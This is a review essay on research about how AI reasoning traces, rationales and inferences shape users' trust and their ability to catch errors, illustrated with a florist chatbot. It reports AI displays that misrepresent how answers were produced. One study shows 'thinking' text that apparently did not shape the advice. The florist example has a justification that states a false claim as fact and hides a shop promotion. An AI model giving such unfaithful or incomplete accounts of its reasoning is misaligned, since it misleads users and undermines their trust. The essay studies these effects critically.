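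*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often. Their trust in a chatbot's answers had almost no correlation with how often they said they double-checked those answers (0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17). Each measure came from a single question, and people may misreport their habits, so a weak link could still exist. But builders can't assume that users who report less trust will check more.

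Even text that had no influence on the reply can raise users' trust. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before each reply, two groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, which promised empathy to one group and expert guidance to the other. A third group saw no panel. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and the replies from separate prompts, and the reply prompt was the same for everyone, so the thoughts apparently had no influence on the advice.

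People who saw the expert thoughts gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from people who saw no thoughts. The empathetic thoughts raised ratings of emotional responsiveness from 35.2 to 49.1. One participant said the expert thoughts had affirmed that the information came from what the chatbot considered reliable sources, but Cox and colleagues had told GPT-4o to write that its advice would rest on reliable knowledge. Some people found the empathy fake or patronising, and one wanted simple answers, "not a pop psych opinion". The researchers measured only people's impressions, so it is unknown whether the thoughts made people better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

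### Whether reasoning helps people catch mistakes

Palod and colleagues measured both acceptance rates. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different things alongside the answers:

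| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Showing people the full trace raised their acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These results don't support the researchers' own conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. People who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but so did people who saw no explanation. Only the one-sided explanation in favour of the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers,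 by about 4 points.

These differences are all uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 14 points, and larger if individual people tend to accept or reject everything. The full trace's effect on correct answers is about that large, and the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers when people saw arguments on both sides is well within the margin.

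Which display is best also depends on how often the system is right. Half the answers in this study were wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a system that was right 95% of the time, the full trace would lead to good decisions in

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.46 ≈ 74%

of cases, compared with about 67% for the arguments on both sides, which would put people off more of the correct answers. In reality, people would probably accept more answers of every kind from a system that was usually right. A wrong answer can also do much more harm than a good one that somebody turns down, so an evaluator should report both rates as well as the combined figure.

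People were poor judges of which explanations reflected how the model had worked. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided explanation after R1 had answered.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This may be because R1's traces were more confused when its answers were wrong. If so, replacing a raw trace with a tidy summary could hide a sign that the answer is wrong.

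A much larger experiment tested what happens when people know something that the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire imaginary candidates. For each candidate, people made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, people also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it.

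One group saw no reasoning with the recommendation. Another saw a brief line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation:

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra knowledge | Accuracy gain from the extra knowledge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
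| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

When people had the extra knowledge, extensive reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4.4 percentage points. The effect was small but in the wrong direction, because this was when people had the most reason to overrule the AI. Shortening the reasoning barely helped.

The smaller accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Each gain is the change in accuracy from the first 20 rounds to the second 20. The reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20, when the AI was better at the task than they were. Their gains may have been smaller partly because they started from a higher level, so the smaller gains don't prove that the reasoning made their final decisions worse.

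A clearer layout can make reasoning easier to follow, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it helps people catch errors. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned R1's reasoning traces into two interactive diagrams, one made of nested blocks and the other a timeline. Eighteen people each read three traces, one in each diagram and one as plain text. The traces concerned a reading-comprehension question, an arithmetic problem and a logic puzzle. People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the diagrams (a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text) and rated the timeline as significantly easier to use. But 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly with plain text, compared with 17 and 16 with the diagrams. The questions were too easy for any layout to improve much on plain text.

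### What people do in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how people respond to answers when, unlike participants in an experiment, they have not been asked to judge them. The study uses 489,283 exchanges from ShareChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. A language model labelled each user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it (such as by asking for a source) or challenging it.

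Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply. The rest count as accepted, meaning only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. Some users may have checked it elsewhere. Scrutiny varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

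Reasoning traces had no consistent association with how users reacted. In ShareChat, users leaned towards challenging answers with a visible trace instead of checking them, while in WildChat they leaned towards checking. The two collections contain different users and models, so neither pattern shows how a trace affects users' reactions. Biswas and Lin also didn't know which answers were correct, so some users may have challenged correct answers, which wouldn't have helped them.

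Another of their findings bears on how to word a rationale. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. "Florists recommend buying early" sounds like a reason but gives the husband nothing he can check. He could compare a less impressive-sounding rationale, such as "Cut roses keep for three weeks", with how long his own flowers have lasted.

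A chatbot's tone can also affect whether users accept its errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to look up information and could check its answers. Some participants checked everything, and others never saw a need to check. When the answers were wrong, participants agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one. A team that compares two rationales should therefore word them with equal warmth, or the results may reflect differences in tone.

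None of these studies showed people a chatbot's commonsense inferences and then measured whether they caught its faulty replies. Cox and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that came closer to showing inferences. Göldi and colleagues added statements such as "I believe that the user stated..." to a chatbot, and people felt more strongly that it had behaved as expected. Schmidmaier and colleagues gave a mental health chatbot brief reflections such as "That makes me sad", which made it seem more empathetic. Like the thinking panel, these displays improved people's impressions of the chatbot, but that is weak evidence of how they affect people's decisions.

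### Asking the user instead of explaining

The husband needs no help to judge whether roses keep for three weeks, whereas someone who can't solve a physics problem has to judge the answer largely by its explanation. In the exam study, people who said they immediately knew an answer judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, and no kind of explanation raised that figure. These groups were small, but the result makes sense. For an everyday inference, it may be enough to state the assumption without arguing for it.

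Users also know things that no model could infer, such as when the party is and whether his wife likes roses. The hiring experiment suggests that people may not make full use of such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. A system can ask for this knowledge directly, so that people don't have to remember it while reading an argument for something else. Chen, Gao and Liang propose testing systems that ask for users' insights before making a recommendation. In Pyae's survey, 73.9% of people said they felt comfortable telling a chatbot that it was wrong, so most of these frequent users would probably be willing to answer.

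Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, built a system that asks such questions. Their program, CLUE, handles commands that contain a condition, an action and a goal, such as a request for a reminder to take an umbrella if tomorrow's weather is bad, because the user wants to stay warm. The command doesn't say how an umbrella keeps anyone warm. CLUE looks for the missing link like this:

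1. It splits the command into its three parts.
2. It queries COMET, the model that completes commonsense triples, for chains of statements that could connect the action to the goal.
3. It asks the user why bringing an umbrella helps them stay warm, and offers up to five candidate answers and "None of the above". The candidates include "Because I stay dry" and "Because the umbrella gets wet".
4. The user picks one and explains the choice. In the published example, the user picks staying dry and adds that being dry keeps them warm.
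5. CLUE stores the confirmed link for later use. If the user rejects all the candidates, it asks for an explanation and stores that.

With the best search method, CLUE's top candidate correctly linked the action to the goal for 42 of 132 commands. An expert who could look further down the list found a valid link for 67, so a system that silently used its first guess would have missed 25 of them.

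In the user study, 29 people with backgrounds in computing or engineering worked through 288 commands. An older system, CORGI, could fully connect 65 of them to their goals. CLUE took over when CORGI failed and connected another 23. Arabshahi and colleagues correctly report this as a 35% higher success rate (23 ÷ 65), but the share of commands connected rose only from 23% to 31%. Most commands still failed, partly because the system needed a complete logical proof and COMET's knowledge was patchy. Current models would produce much better candidates. The study measured only whether the system could explain a command, not whether it then carried out the command any better.

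The system should store users' corrections about one person separately from those about the world, and somebody should review these general corrections before the system uses them with everyone. If the husband says that roses make his wife think of funerals, the system should remember this but use it only with him. If he jokes that roses last forever, it shouldn't store that at all.

Questions also cost users time, and a florist who queries every assumption will soon lose customers. As a rough rule, the system should ask if

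chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of the bad reply > cost of the question

Suppose a wasted bouquet annoys the husband as much as ten needless questions. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, the left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 1, so the system should ask. If the chance is 2%, the left side is 0.2 and the system should not ask. The rule assumes the user will know the answer. If the system can find out how long cut roses last, it should do so and correct the reply before showing it to anyone.

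ReIn, a method from Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) for airline and shop customer-service agents, doesn't show users its diagnosis of a problem. A separate language model checks the conversation for requests that are ambiguous or that the service can't fulfil. When it finds one, it writes a diagnosis and a recovery plan and inserts them into the agent's internal reasoning before the agent acts. In simulated conversations, the agent completed its task substantially more often with ReIn, without any change to its model or standing instructions.

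Hiding the diagnosis is sensible when the user can't act on it. A passenger who wants a service the airline doesn't offer needs a human agent, and gains nothing from reading that their request was an "unsupported action". But if a customer asks to cancel "that one", only the customer knows which order they mean. ReIn's plan for such ambiguous requests is to file an internal error report, which may help the company later, but the agent should also ask the customer. Kim and colleagues used simulated users, so their results don't show how people would feel about an agent that had privately classified their request as an error.

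### Guesses about the user

The inferences considered so far are mostly about flowers. Dialogue systems also draw inferences about the user, which can be intrusive if they are right or insulting if they are wrong. "He may feel guilty about something" might be a reasonable guess about a man buying roses on a Tuesday, but few men would want to see it on a shop's screen, especially if their wives could see it too.

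Such guesses can influence replies even when users don't see them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. They could also shift that activity towards a chosen value. When they asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its activity towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A user would have no reason to suspect that the model's guess about their class had affected the answer.

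The prototype TalkTuner shows a model's four guesses about the user beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage, and lets users correct them. For example, a user can set the gender to male and have the model answer again. In a study with 19 people, mostly students and researchers with a technical background, participants appreciated seeing the guesses, which helped them expose biased replies and feel more in control. The group was small and probably more curious about such things than most customers.

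The display can itself introduce stereotypes. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users of each type, with instructions to make the user's gender or class show. The probes picked the right category for 91% to 98% of test conversations generated the same way, but this accuracy partly reflects how language models portray women or poor people. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A real flower shop customer who doesn't fit the pattern could get a confident but wrong label for their income, and would then have to correct it before buying anything.

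A builder can avoid much of this by having the system ask for the fact it needs instead of disclosing a guess about the person. The florist needs to know the husband's budget and the occasion, and it can ask for both without guessing his social class or whether he feels guilty. If a guess about a trait influences replies when it shouldn't, as with the flights to Hawaii, the builder should remove that influence instead of showing the guess and leaving every customer to fix the problem.

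A few personal inferences have to be visible. If the system leaves out lilies because it remembers from an earlier visit that they make the wife sneeze, the husband should be able to see this and correct it, because she may just have had a cold. The wording can stay close to what he said, such as "You mentioned that lilies make her sneeze". "Your wife has allergies" goes further than the evidence and sounds like a medical record.

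### One faulty reply, two disclosures

The husband, then, has told the system that the party is in three weeks, and the system has told him to take a dozen red roses home today. The log contains the inference "cut roses keep for a month". The builder's tests show that the system makes this mistake much less often when that sentence is corrected, and that it suggests roses less often without the shop's instruction to promote them. Here are two ways to tell the husband about it:

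| Wording | Text shown under the reply |
|---|---|
| As a justification | "I suggested taking red roses home today because they are a classic birthday gift and will stay fresh until the party." |
| As an assumption to check | "I'm assuming that cut roses stay fresh for three weeks. If that sounds wrong, would you like to collect them the day before the party? The shop has also asked me to suggest red roses this week." |

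Both texts contain the false inference. The justification puts it after an undisputed statement and states it as fact, so a customer in a hurry may agree with the part about the classic gift and miss the rest. It also omits the promotion. The other text starts with the doubtful claim, gives the husband an easy way to act on his doubt, and discloses that the shop has its own reason for suggesting red roses. Neither includes a theory about why he is shopping for a present three weeks early.

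The closest evidence for preferring the assumption is the exam study, in which people accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when shown an explanation in favour and 46.9% when shown arguments on both sides. That difference is within the margin of error, and the participants were judging chemistry and physics answers. A builder should therefore test both wordings on customers, showing some this faulty reply and others a sound one, such as the same advice for a party tomorrow. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is about 7 points.

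The sound reply matters because the system won't know which of its replies are faulty, so it will also state assumptions under good advice. A customer whose party is tomorrow would read "I'm assuming that cut roses stay fresh until tomorrow" and might well wonder whether something is wrong with the roses.
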